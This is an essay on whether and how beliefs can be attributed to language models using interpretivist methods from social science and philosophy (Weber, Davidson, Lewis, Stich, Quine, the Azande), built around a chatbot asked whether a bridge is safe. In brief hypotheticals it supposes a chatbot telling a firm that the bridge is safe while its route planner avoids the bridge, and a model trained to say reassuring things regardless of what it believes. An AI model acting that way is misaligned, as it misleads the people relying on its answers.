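# Attributing beliefs to AI models by interpretation, and where it fails

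## Two ideas called interpretivism, and what there is to interpret in a language model

In social science and philosophy, interpretation means working out what someone believes and wants from what they say and do. Everyone does this every day, and scholars have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it can explain behaviour as well as natural science explains what it studies. The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Suppose a haulage firm asks a chatbot whether a bridge will carry a loaded lorry, and the chatbot answers that the bridge is safe. Does it believe this, and how would anyone tell?

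The word "interpretivism" has two relevant meanings. Social scientists use it for a method of explaining what people say and do by attributing to them beliefs that make sense together. Philosophers of mind use it for a theory of what belief is, which some of them call "interpretationism". According to this theory, a system has a belief if and only if the best interpretation of the system attributes that belief to it. An investigator can use the method to look for a chatbot's beliefs and still be mistaken about what they are. The theory is bolder, because it implies that the best interpretation cannot be mistaken.

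### Explaining people by what they believe

The classic statement of the method comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Weber defines sociology as interpreting social action in order to explain its course causally, and he counts behaviour as action only so far as the person attaches a meaning to it. Anyone who watches a man swing an axe at a log understands by direct observation that he is chopping wood. To explain why, the observer also has to know his motive, which places the act in a wider context where it makes sense. The man may be earning a wage, gathering firewood, amusing himself or working off a fit of rage. Weber quotes the saying that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar" to show that the observer need not have lived through anything similar.

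Weber insisted that an interpretation can make perfect sense and still be false. People conceal their motives even from themselves, and two acts that look the same can come from opposite motives. However plausible an interpretation is, it remains a hypothesis until someone has checked it against what actually happened. Weber therefore required an explanation to show why the act makes sense given its reasons, by ordinary standards of thought, and to be supported by some evidence that people in that situation usually act that way. Gresham's law, which predicts that undervalued coins will disappear from circulation, meets both requirements because the reasoning is clear and the monetary statistics agree with it.

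In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made the stronger claim that meanings help make an action what it is. A committee member who raises her hand at the right moment is voting only because the people in the room distinguish a free choice from a forced one and a valid vote from an invalid one. Without those distinctions, she would just be raising her hand. Taylor also gives the example of negotiation. According to the account he relies on, social life in the traditional Japanese village rested on unanimous decision, and the villagers had no place for the idea of two separate parties who enter talks, bargain in good faith or break off. Taylor concludes that they lacked the practice of negotiation as well as the words for it.

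It is hard to check an interpretation against plain facts, because an interpreter defends her reading of one remark by pointing to her readings of other remarks, which rest on further readings. Philosophers call this the hermeneutical circle. Taylor concedes that if a critic does not find that the whole makes sense, the interpreter has no further argument to offer, and he thinks that people who study human life should learn to accept this. He also holds that meaning is always meaning for a subject, a condition that matters for machines. A snow crystal has a pattern, but there is nobody for whom the pattern expresses anything, so an observer's choice of which features to count as the same is arbitrary.

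In political science, *Mapping The Field* (Bevir and Rhodes, 2015) puts belief at the centre of the interpretive method. Bevir and Rhodes hold that people act on their beliefs, and that anything else influences an action only through the person's beliefs and desires. They oppose colleagues who look for general laws, or at least for correlations that can serve as laws. Such a colleague might explain a Labour vote in Britain by saying that the voter is working-class. Bevir and Rhodes reply that a voter's class does not determine which class she thinks she belongs to or what she thinks her interests are. Some working-class voters consider themselves middle-class and do not want more redistribution. Others think they would do well under a Conservative government but vote Labour because they want to live in a fair society.

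Measuring one attitude and correlating it with the vote does not help much either. A person who cares about social justice may vote Conservative if she expects Labour to drop its manifesto. Her concern for justice leads to a Labour vote only when combined with other beliefs and desires, and Bevir and Rhodes conclude that an interpreter can make sense of any single belief only by placing it in a wider web of beliefs. They therefore explain actions through narratives that connect them to the beliefs and desires behind them. They judge rival narratives by how closely each fits the agreed facts, how many facts it covers and whether it is consistent. Weber was more willing to use statistics to test an interpretation, but he too denied that a regularity nobody can make sense of amounts to understanding.

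Interpretivists can use quantitative methods as well as interviews and old letters. Bevir and Rhodes say that no techniques are exclusively interpretive, and they accept surveys, statistics and formal models so long as the investigator treats the results as evidence of what people believe. This is useful for studying language models, where much of the evidence is numerical. Some computational researchers now describe their goal as measuring meaning. In *Interpretivism and AI*, the sociologist Carrie Friese objects that measurement may aid interpretation but has a different goal.

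### A theory of what belief is

Everything so far concerns how to find out what someone believes. Interpretivism about belief is one answer to a different question, which is what having a belief consists in. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, says that to believe is to be aptly interpretable as believing. On this view the interpreter is what makes the subject a believer, and Curry adds that this is not a claim about how easily anyone can discover beliefs.

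Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds a bold version of the idea in the writings of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. It says that our best judgements about what a person believes always match what she actually believes, and that we can know this without empirical research. Byrne illustrates the claim with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what you believe and desire. The philosopher Krzysztof Poslajko takes the core of the view to be that there would be no mental states without the everyday practice of ascribing them. He also reports the standard objections that the theory covertly treats the mind as a fiction and that it is circular. The theory looks circular because interpreting seems to be something that only a creature with beliefs could do.

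An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) shows the appeal of interpretivism. A visitor called Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Philosophers who find this case persuasive, including interpretivists, think that what matters is the pattern in what Rudolfo does and would do. Their main opponents, the representationalists, hold that a belief is a representation stored in the mind and used in certain ways, so behaviour is only an outward sign of it. By the Encyclopedia's estimate, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representationalist picture.

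A person can use the interpretive method without accepting interpretivism about belief, and vice versa. Two historians, Okafor and Lind, might want to explain why an engineer, now long dead, certified a footbridge that later collapsed. Okafor reads his calculations and letters, learns that he walked his children across the bridge every Sunday, and concludes that he believed it was sound. But she also thinks that a belief is a state of the brain, and that his brain could have been in a different state from the one that all the records suggest. So she uses the interpretive method but rejects interpretivism. Lind is an interpretivist, since he thinks there is no fact about what the engineer believed beyond what the best interpretation of him would attribute to him. Yet instead of interpreting the letters, he explains the signature by the fees that engineers earned and the rate at which firms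 of that kind passed faulty designs.

Okafor would treat the chatbot's answer about the bridge as evidence of an inner state, but evidence that a look inside could overturn. Lind first has to say what his ideal interpreter is allowed to know. Facts about the chatbot's insides are irrelevant if the interpreter sees only what the chatbot prints, but they may settle what the chatbot believes if the interpreter sees everything. When introducing the Ideal Interpreter, Byrne at first leaves the details of its knowledge and powers almost entirely open.

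### Belief, desire and degrees of confidence

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. For example, a lorry driver may believe that a bridge is safe, while the inspector doubts it and the mayor hopes it is. To believe a proposition is to regard it as true, and to desire something is to want it to be the case. Philosophers dispute whether such states exist, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* notes, but people rely on them in everyday explanations of action. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants some.

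An interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together, because what people do depends on both. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. Likewise, when a driver says "The bridge is safe", her statement is good evidence that she believes it if she wants to inform her listener, but much weaker evidence if she says it to get home by six.

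Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, which formal models express as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Two drivers with credences of 0.75 and 0.999 that a bridge is safe might both tell a friend that it is, but only the second should drive a school bus over it. People also hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them at any given moment. A driver can believe that the bridge's weight limit is eighteen tonnes while she is asleep. Philosophers call this a standing belief, and it becomes an occurrent belief when she sees the sign and thinks about it. Some writers add tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would accept at once, such as that the bridge will not hold an ocean liner.

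### How a language model produces an answer

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give an account of the machinery written for philosophers, and an interpreter needs only part of it. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

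After "To be or not to", the token "be" will probably get the highest value. The program writes a whole answer, such as "The bridge is safe", by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the sequence and running the computation again on the longer text.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections in the network. Training sets them, and they ordinarily stay the same between conversations. The activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text. Each token starts as a generic list of numbers, which the layers revise using information from the other tokens. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", these revisions can add information about the class to the numbers for "it".

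Training has two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues any text in a plausible way. Asked about the bridge, it might answer, or it might add four more questions, as if continuing a driving-theory quiz. In posttraining, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on examples of requests with suitable replies, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to favour output that is helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out reasoning before they answer.

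The fact that a language model predicts tokens does not show that it believes nothing. Millière and Buckner call the inference from token prediction to a lack of beliefs the redescription fallacy. It overlooks posttraining, which optimises the model for other things, and it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The failure of this inference does not show that the model believes anything, and only a study of the trained model can settle what it has learned to do.

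The probability of a token is also easy to confuse with a degree of belief. Suppose a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 after the words "The bridge is". If most of the remaining 0.4 is on "strong", "sound" and "fine", the 0.6 reflects a choice of words and is little evidence of doubt. Millière and Buckner report an argument that one cannot reliably infer degrees of belief in propositions from the probabilities of tokens.

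A second possible match pairs the weights with standing beliefs, since both last, and the activations with occurrent ones. This has some merit, but the weights contain no list of sentences held true, and the same weights can produce "safe" after one prompt and "unsafe" after another. An interpreter would have to find out, among other things, whether the weights store anything that deserves to be called a standing belief.

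### What an interpreter has to go on

Neither Weber nor Taylor was writing about language models, and Weber's text contains a reason to exclude them. He says a machine is intelligible only through the purposes of the people who make and use it. On that view, "the bridge is safe" has a meaning for the haulage firm and for the people whose writing went into the training data, but it is a mistake to ask what it means to the chatbot. Taylor's condition about a subject also counts against interpreting the chatbot, unless someone can say who or what the subject is. Bevir and Rhodes's argument against causal laws doesn't carry over either, because it relies on people's ability to reason and choose otherwise, whereas a network's output follows from arithmetic and, usually, a random draw. These are reasons for care, but one can still attribute a belief as a hypothesis, in Weber's sense, and test whether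 it holds up.

The most plentiful evidence is what the model says, but the model can answer correctly for the wrong reason. The exact sentence may have appeared in its training text, or the model may have responded to a superficial feature of the question that tends to go with "safe". Millière and Buckner recommend the precautions that psychologists take with human subjects, especially new questions and controlled comparisons. In the bridge example, an interpreter might ask the model what load the bridge could bear, whether a lorry twice as heavy should use it, and what an inspector would need to see before closing it.

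Many models now run inside larger programs, known as agents, that let them use outside tools such as databases. This gives them something closer to conduct. If the chatbot tells the firm that the bridge is safe but then uses the route planner to send every lorry on a forty-kilometre detour, the detour is evidence that it doesn't believe its answer, just as the engineer's Sunday walks were evidence that he believed his certificate. The evidence isn't decisive, because the model might have chosen the longer road to avoid tolls. We can infer what it believes from the detour only if we assume something about what it is trying to achieve.

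Written reasoning deserves less trust than a diary kept during the act, even though it resembles one and so looks like still better evidence. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the content and logical validity of a model's written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and models trained on invalid or nonsensical steps sometimes performed better. A passage about the bridge's age, materials and last inspection may have played little part in producing the word "safe". Weber likewise allowed that the motives people honestly report may have played little part in what they did.

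Activations give an interpreter a complete record of what went on inside the model while it answered, which no historian has ever had for a human subject. The record is hard to read. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a piece of information from the activations. For example, a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and a probe can learn to tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. That alone shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have erased the information about number from a model's activations, and the model then became worse at matching verbs to subjects. It is much harder to tell whether anything comparable works for a belief about a bridge, because there is no agreed account of what a belief would look like in the activations, whereas everyone agrees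 on the two values of grammatical number.

An interpreter can also use the model's history. Bevir and Rhodes explain a person's first web of beliefs partly by the tradition she inherits, and training plays a comparable part for a model. Knowing how the model was trained can help an interpreter judge whether it had any chance to learn about this bridge. People also ranked the model's answers during posttraining, and if they preferred reassuring ones, the model may have a motive to say "safe" whether or not it believes it, so the answer is weaker evidence of what the model takes to be true.

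Weber regretted that those who study people can seldom run a proper experiment. They often have to imagine a motive away and guess what would have happened without it, a procedure he thought dangerous. Experiments on a language model are easier to run. An investigator can ask the same model the question about the bridge a thousand times, with no memory carried over, and change one detail each time: the weight of the lorry, the date of the last inspection, or whether the person asking is already halfway across. But the answers can also change with differences in wording that have nothing to do with bridges, so the interpreter has to decide which of these changes to count as evidence.

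## How an interpreter works out one belief from a whole web

However many questions an interpreter asks a chatbot about a bridge, she gets only sentences. To infer beliefs from them, she has to know what the chatbot means by its words, but people normally work out what someone means by relying on what they think that person believes. Philosophers study the hardest form of this problem, in which the interpreter starts with no knowledge of the subject's beliefs, desires or meanings. Donald Davidson named it radical interpretation in 1973, building on a thought experiment by his teacher W. V. Quine. An interpreter knows more than this when a chatbot writes in English, but the extreme case reveals assumptions she makes without noticing when she and her subject seem to share a language.

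### Solving for belief and meaning together

Davidson allows his interpreter very little evidence. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, the interpreter may know which sentences a speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, and in what circumstances. She can observe this before she understands a word. Suppose she lodges with a family whose language she doesn't know, and on some mornings the grandmother looks out of the window and says "Sela brum". Without knowing what the sentence means, the interpreter can tell that the grandmother holds it true.

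Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, describes holding a sentence true as the product of two forces, what the sentence means to the speaker and what the speaker believes. As a rough formula:

speaker holds sentence s true ⇔ for some proposition p, s means p to the speaker, and the speaker believes p

The interpreter observes only which sentences the speaker holds true. This depends on both what the speaker means by the sentences and what the speaker believes, and she could work out either if she knew the other. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concludes that she needs a theory that interprets the speaker's utterances and specifies the speaker's beliefs at the same time.

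The interpreter records that over two months the grandmother says "Sela brum" on eighteen mornings, and that it is raining on seventeen of them. She then assumes that most of the grandmother's beliefs are true and that they are consistent with one another. Davidson thinks interpretation has to start this way, because nobody can find out in detail what the grandmother believes before understanding what she says. Next, the interpreter looks for a condition that, in her own opinion, is met just when the grandmother holds the sentence true. Rain is the obvious candidate, so she translates the sentence as "It is raining" and thereby attributes to the grandmother, on each of those mornings, the belief that it is raining.

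On the one dry morning, a neighbour was hosing down the windows. Perhaps the grandmother took the spray for rain, or perhaps the sentence means "Water is running down the glass" and she was right all eighteen times. Davidson's interpreter chooses between such options by preferring simple theories and by using what she knows about how people are brought up and what mistakes they tend to make. The interpreter also considers other sentences. If the family uses "brum" when pointing at dark clouds, "rain" is the better translation and the grandmother made a mistake. A later sentence could still lead the interpreter to revise both the translation and the belief she attributed to the grandmother.

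People do the same with speakers of their own language. In Davidson's example, two friends watch a ketch sail past, and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, but they differ in how far back the smaller mast stands. The speaker may have misjudged its position and so have a false belief about the boat. Or he may have seen it correctly and use the word "yawl" for what his companion calls a ketch. Davidson thinks the second explanation is more plausible if the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view, because it makes his beliefs about what is in front of him reasonable. If the boat were half a mile away in a haze, the same remark would be better evidence of a mistake.

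A chatbot's answer can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the sign at the bridge gives a weight limit of 18 tonnes, but the chatbot tells the haulage firm the limit is about 20 tons. The chatbot may be wrong about the bridge. It may instead have the limit right and be using American tons, which are 2,000 pounds (about 907 kilograms) each, so 20 of them come to 18.1 tonnes. Or it may know nothing about this bridge and have produced a figure that would sound plausible for any bridge of its size.

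The interpreter first asks how many kilograms there are in a ton, and the chatbot says 907. This favours the American reading only a little, since the chatbot may know what an American ton is and still have meant metric tons when it described the bridge. She next asks, without using the word "ton", whether a lorry weighing 19,000 kilograms can cross. If the chatbot put the limit at 20 metric tons, it should say yes. It says no, which is good evidence that it meant American tons, but it would also say no if it had made up the figure of 20 American tons. So she asks about the next bridge upstream, where the limit is 30 tonnes. The chatbot says 33 tons, which is correct in American tons and would be a surprising coincidence if it were inventing its figures.

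At each step the interpreter assumed that "kilogram" and "cross" have their usual meanings, that the chatbot can do arithmetic, and that it is trying to give the firm correct figures. She could test any of these assumptions, but only by relying on the others. Unlike with the friend at the harbour, she can also choose whether to ask all her questions in one conversation or start a new one for each. In a single conversation the chatbot may fit its later answers to its first, while across separate conversations it may switch units.

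### Lewis's Karl

David Lewis (1974) gave the problem a more general form in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. At the start we know none of this, but we know everything about Karl as a physical system. Lewis states the problem as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." P includes how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body is doing, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. "The rest" consists of his beliefs and desires, both as we would express them and as he would, and the meanings of his sentences.

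Davidson's interpreter knows far less than Lewis's, because she has only behaviour as evidence. Chalmers (2025) draws this contrast in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, and adapts Lewis's version to AI by starting from computational facts. Lewis treats Davidson's problem as part of his own. Davidson starts with the sentences that Karl holds true in his own language, and works out what they mean and what Karl believes. Lewis must first use P, the physical facts about Karl, to work out which sentences Karl holds true.

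Lewis wants to know how the physical facts about Karl determine what Karl believes. He imagines an all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question. No one could carry out the interpreter's investigation, and Lewis isn't recommending it. He assumes that two physically identical Karls must have the same beliefs. For an interpretivist about belief, this also settles what the ideal interpreter is allowed to know, which Byrne left open.

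P doesn't mention beliefs, so the interpreter needs principles that connect beliefs to physical facts. Lewis proposes six, which he takes from common sense about people. One is charity, which requires that Karl should mostly believe and desire what he ought to. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to put this in terms of decision theory: of the things that Karl could have done, he should have done the one with the highest expected utility, given his own beliefs and desires. Suppose that a driver crosses a bridge to save an hour, and that for her a collapse would be 10,000 times as bad as losing the hour. If c is her credence that the bridge will collapse, crossing makes sense only if

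c × 10,000 < 1

So her credence in a collapse must be below one in 10,000. But a higher credence would explain her crossing equally well if she minded a collapse less, so Lewis solves for beliefs and desires together.

His other four principles concern language. Karl and the people he talks to should try to say only what is true, and should expect this of one another. A finite and reasonably simple set of rules should generate the meanings of Karl's sentences. What he is disposed to say should reveal what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret. And a belief of his should be the same whether we express it in his language or in ours.

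Lewis also disagrees with Davidson about where to begin. He thinks a method like Davidson's, which starts from the sentences Karl accepts, puts too much weight on language. Davidson held that there is no propositional thought without communication. Lewis would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, treating his speech as just more movement to explain, and only then assign meanings to his sentences. This order helps little with a chatbot that only answers questions, since almost everything it does is speech. It works better with an agent that also plans routes and sends out lorries. If no order works, Lewis would let the all-knowing interpreter try every complete solution and keep those that fit the principles best.

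Nine years later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He describes a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In one defective calculator of this model, the state has different effects, and nobody looking at that calculator alone would have reason to connect the state with that number. But Lewis says the state stores the number there too, because it does so in calculators of that model generally. He concludes that the correct interpretation of Karl comes from the best scheme for his kind, even if the scheme fits Karl badly. If a language model has an internal state that ordinarily amounts to believing that a bridge is safe, the same reasoning would let an interpreter attribute that belief in a conversation where the model behaves oddly. She would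 first have to show that such a state exists and decide whether the relevant kind is this one model or a larger family of models.

### Charity and humanity

Davidson argues that an interpreter has to use the principle of charity. The grandmother can be wrong about rain on one dry morning only because her sentence is about rain, and the interpreter's only reason to think it is about rain is that she usually says it when rain is falling. If she were wrong most of the time, nothing would connect the sentence with rain, so there would be no mistake about rain to attribute to her. Davidson argues from this that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours. A Lander University entry separates his principle into two parts. The interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought, and assumes that the speaker is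 responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would.

Charity seems likely to make an interpreter find that everyone agrees with her. Lewis accepts that she judges what Karl ought to believe by her own opinion, and asks whether she would do better to use an opinion she doesn't hold. A crude form of the principle, which just maximises the number of true beliefs, is worse because it ignores whether the interpreter can explain a mistake as one that almost anyone would have made. It favours translating the grandmother's sentence as "Water is running down the glass", since this makes the grandmother right eighteen times instead of seventeen.

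In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. The interpreter should assume that the speaker's beliefs and desires connect with one another and with reality much as her own do. MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* quotes Daniel Dennett's version, in which she attributes the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". For example, a driver who has crossed the bridge every day since vandals changed the 18 on the sign to 13 might say that the limit is 13 tonnes. An interpreter applying crude charity would look for some sense in which this is true. Under the principle of humanity, she would attribute a false belief to the driver, because anyone who had read that sign would have it too.

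Davidson's own position is closer to Grandy's than the contrast suggests, since he makes room for errors that the interpreter can explain. Lewis builds the allowance into the principle of charity. He requires a single method of learning from evidence, I, that would lead us to our beliefs and Karl to his:

I(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs
I(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

Similarly, he requires that a single set of basic values produce our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with Karl's beliefs. The match is only approximate because training may have changed Karl's method or values. For example, Karl may have learned to be wary of hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel.

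A language model's evidence is mostly text. Suppose that engineers strengthened the bridge last year, but nearly all the training documents give the old limit of 12 tonnes. If the chatbot says 12, an interpreter who follows Grandy or Lewis will attribute a false belief and be able to explain it. Dennett's wording is much harder to apply in general, because nobody can imagine what they would believe after processing trillions of words without ever having seen a bridge. Lewis's version doesn't depend on imagination, but it makes the substantial assumption that the model learns from evidence roughly as people do. An interpreter who builds that assumption into her method can't then cite her results as evidence for it.

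### Mrs T and the rest of the web

So far, the interpreter has used the subject's other beliefs as evidence. The interpreter needed to know what the chatbot thought about kilograms to find out what it thought about the bridge. Holism is the stronger claim that what a belief is about depends on its links to many other beliefs, so that a subject without enough of those other beliefs would not have the belief at all.

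*Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (Stich, 1983) describes the best-known case, that of Mrs T, who had worked for Stephen Stich's family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she would still recount what had happened and explain how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, forgetting first the difference between the Senate and the House, then what a president does, then who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death, when someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he had been assassinated. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether people who are assassinated die, and she no longer remembered what dying was.

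Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and almost all of them said no. He uses their answer against the theory that a belief is a sentence stored in the head, and that which belief it is depends on the effects it would have in combination with other sentences. If Mrs T's beliefs were written on a tiny screen in her brain, her illness would have wiped them off until "McKinley was assassinated" was almost the only one left. That sentence would be unchanged, and if the others came back, it would combine with them as before and she would again infer that McKinley was dead. So according to the theory, she still believes that McKinley was assassinated. If the people Stich asked are right, a person must actually have the related beliefs to hold this one, and it isn't enough that the sentence would combine with them if they were there.

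Stich idealises the story by assuming that the illness erased Mrs T's memories and left her reasoning intact. If the memories were still stored but she couldn't reach them, it would be less clear that she had lost the belief. Stich also warns that people's intuitions about belief depend on how the question is put, and he doesn't want to rest his whole case on them. But the same pattern appears in people whose memories are intact. His eight-year-old son could say that E = mc², and Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy would express a radically different belief with the same words after studying physics for a decade or two.

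In *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of the same book, Stich argues that there is no set point at which a person has lost too many linked beliefs for the attribution to hold. As Mrs T's illness progressed, her belief became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated. He concludes that to say what someone believes is to say that her state is similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to say the same words. Two beliefs can be similar in the effects they tend to have, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what their words refer to, and the purpose of the conversation determines which of these matters most. Stich imagines two quiz show producers who want to keep a girl called Alice from winning the grand prize. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows it. That objection sounds natural, but if Alice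 had to use the equation to solve a problem, we would be inclined to say that she didn't believe it.

A serious objection to holism is that if every link counted, no two people would ever have the same belief, and Mrs T in her prime would have changed her belief about McKinley whenever she learned something new about presidents. The standard reply also relies on the idea that content comes in degrees. On Stich's account, such small differences leave the beliefs similar enough for the same words to describe both. One drawback of this reply is that a question like "Does she believe it?" may have no answer until someone says what the answer is for. Another is that the attribution depends partly on the person making it, whose own beliefs set the standard of comparison.

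A chatbot would easily pass the test that Mrs T failed. It can define assassination, say that McKinley is dead and name his successor. Because it can produce most of the related sentences, an interpreter learns more by checking whether it uses them together, as it had to when it turned away the 19,000-kilogram lorry.

### When more than one interpretation fits

Quine argued that even with all possible evidence, an interpreter would always have at least two interpretations that fit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his thought experiment, which Davidson built on. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai". A translator writes "Lo, a rabbit". She then asks the speaker "Gavagai?", and he agrees when a rabbit is in view and disagrees when an owl is. A second translator writes "Lo, an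 undetached rabbit-part" and gets the same results, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. Other translators could try "a rabbit time-slice" or "another manifestation of rabbithood".

Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation correct and its rivals wrong, not merely that the correct one is hard to discover. He held that the physical facts determine all other facts, and that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are about how speakers are disposed to behave. The rival translations all fit those facts. Someone who thinks that what happens inside the speaker is also relevant can accept the thought experiment and reject the conclusion.

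Davidson agreed that rival interpretations would always remain, but he thought this did much less harm. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, reports his comparison with temperature. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius, but there is still a fact about whether it is freezing outside. Davidson held that there is likewise a correct answer to whether someone has a certain belief, whichever interpretation is used to state it. In the same way, 18 tonnes and 20 American tons are two ways of stating what the chatbot takes the limit to be. The comparison is convincing only if all the remaining differences between interpretations are like a change of units. But Davidson also says that when people think differently from us, no evidence can force us to decide whether the difference lies in their beliefs or in their concepts. If one interpretation attributes a false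 belief about the boat to the friend at the harbour and another does not, the difference doesn't look like a change of units.

Curry doubts that there is always a single answer to what someone believes. He describes a parishioner who comes to mass every Sunday and professes the creed, but says in Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her deacon concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection, and her priest concludes that she does, though they agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. Davidson would say that one of them is mistaken. Dennett, who judges interpretations by how well they predict behaviour, would say that if both men predict her behaviour equally well in the long run, no deeper fact settles which of them is right. Curry goes further and argues that both may be right, because what someone believes can vary with who is interpreting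 them.

Lewis conceded part of what Quine wanted. He accepted that the meanings of whole sentences don't determine the meanings of the words in them, which is enough to allow for the rabbit-parts. He also accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all his principles, and that several compromises are then equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief might be a case of this. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this his credo and didn't argue for it.

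In the postscript, Lewis says that if several schemes of interpretation tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. We may then attribute to him only what all the schemes agree on or, more daringly, everything that any of them assigns to him. A haulage firm would be wise to take the cautious option. If, on every good interpretation, the chatbot believes a 19,000-kilogram lorry is too heavy for the bridge, the firm can act on that even while interpreters disagree about what the chatbot means by "ton".

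## When strange answers should count as irrational

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity or the principle of humanity looks for sense in what her subject says, but neither principle includes a rule for when to stop. If she never stops, she can't discover that anyone has contradicted himself, because she will always find a reading that removes the contradiction. Anthropologists and philosophers argued about this problem from the 1950s to the early 1980s, often using the example of the Azande of Central Africa, whose beliefs about witches seem to imply a conclusion that the Azande refused to draw.

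### One witch and his clan

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard based *Witchcraft* (1935) on twenty months among the Azande. They blamed witchcraft for practically every death, but they didn't overlook natural causes. When termites ate away the supports of a granary and it fell on a man, the Azande knew that the termites had weakened it. They used witchcraft to explain why it fell just when he was resting underneath. But they considered a farmer incompetent if his crop failed because he lacked experience, and they didn't accept witchcraft as an excuse for adultery.

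According to the Azande, a witch has a special substance in his body, which a post-mortem can reveal. Sons inherit it from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, sets out the difficulty in five steps, which he takes from the philosopher Richard Jennings:

1. All witches, and nobody else, have witchcraft substance.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
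3. A Zande clan is a group of people related through the male line.
4. A certain man in the clan is a witch.
5. Therefore every man in the clan is a witch.

Strictly, the argument also has to assume that the substance can only be inherited. Then the man's father must have had it, and so must every ancestor back to the founder of the clan, who passed it down to every living man in the clan.

In his 1937 book on the Azande, Evans-Pritchard wrote that they "see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions". In practice they regarded only a known witch's close paternal relatives as witches. He thought they didn't perceive the contradiction as a European would, because they had no theoretical interest in witchcraft and their use of the belief never forced the problem on them. He didn't think they were illogical in general, since most of their talk was ordinary common sense,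 and once he had learned their ideas about witchcraft he could use those ideas to reason as they did.

### Winch: standards belong to a way of life

In 1964 the British philosopher Peter Winch argued that Evans-Pritchard had created the problem himself by judging witchcraft as if it were science. Lukes explains in *Synopsis of Winch* that Winch denied the Azande were using their ideas about witches to build a theory of the world. A European who expected those ideas to fit together like a theory had therefore misunderstood them. Winch suggested that Zande rites express an acceptance that misfortune can strike anyone, and help people live with the resentment it causes among neighbours.

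Winch held that standards of rationality belong to particular ways of life. *Some problems about rationality* (Lukes, 1967) quotes him as saying that it would be illogical for a scientist to reject the result of a properly run experiment, and illogical for a religious person to think he could pit his strength against God's. The scientist would be breaking the rules of science, and the religious person those of religion. Winch still accepted that beliefs must be checkable against something independent of the believer, and that any form of rationality requires consistency. But he thought that an outsider has to study a way of life to learn what counts as consistent within it.

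Some of Evans-Pritchard's observations support this. People asked an oracle whether a man's witchcraft was making a particular person ill at the time, never whether he was a witch. A man whom the oracle named would say that he was sorry and had known nothing about it, then blow water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill, which settled the matter. Evans-Pritchard adds that there was nothing remarkable about witches, and that any Zande might be one. People wanted to know who was harming them now, so a proof that the whole clan were witches was of little use to them.

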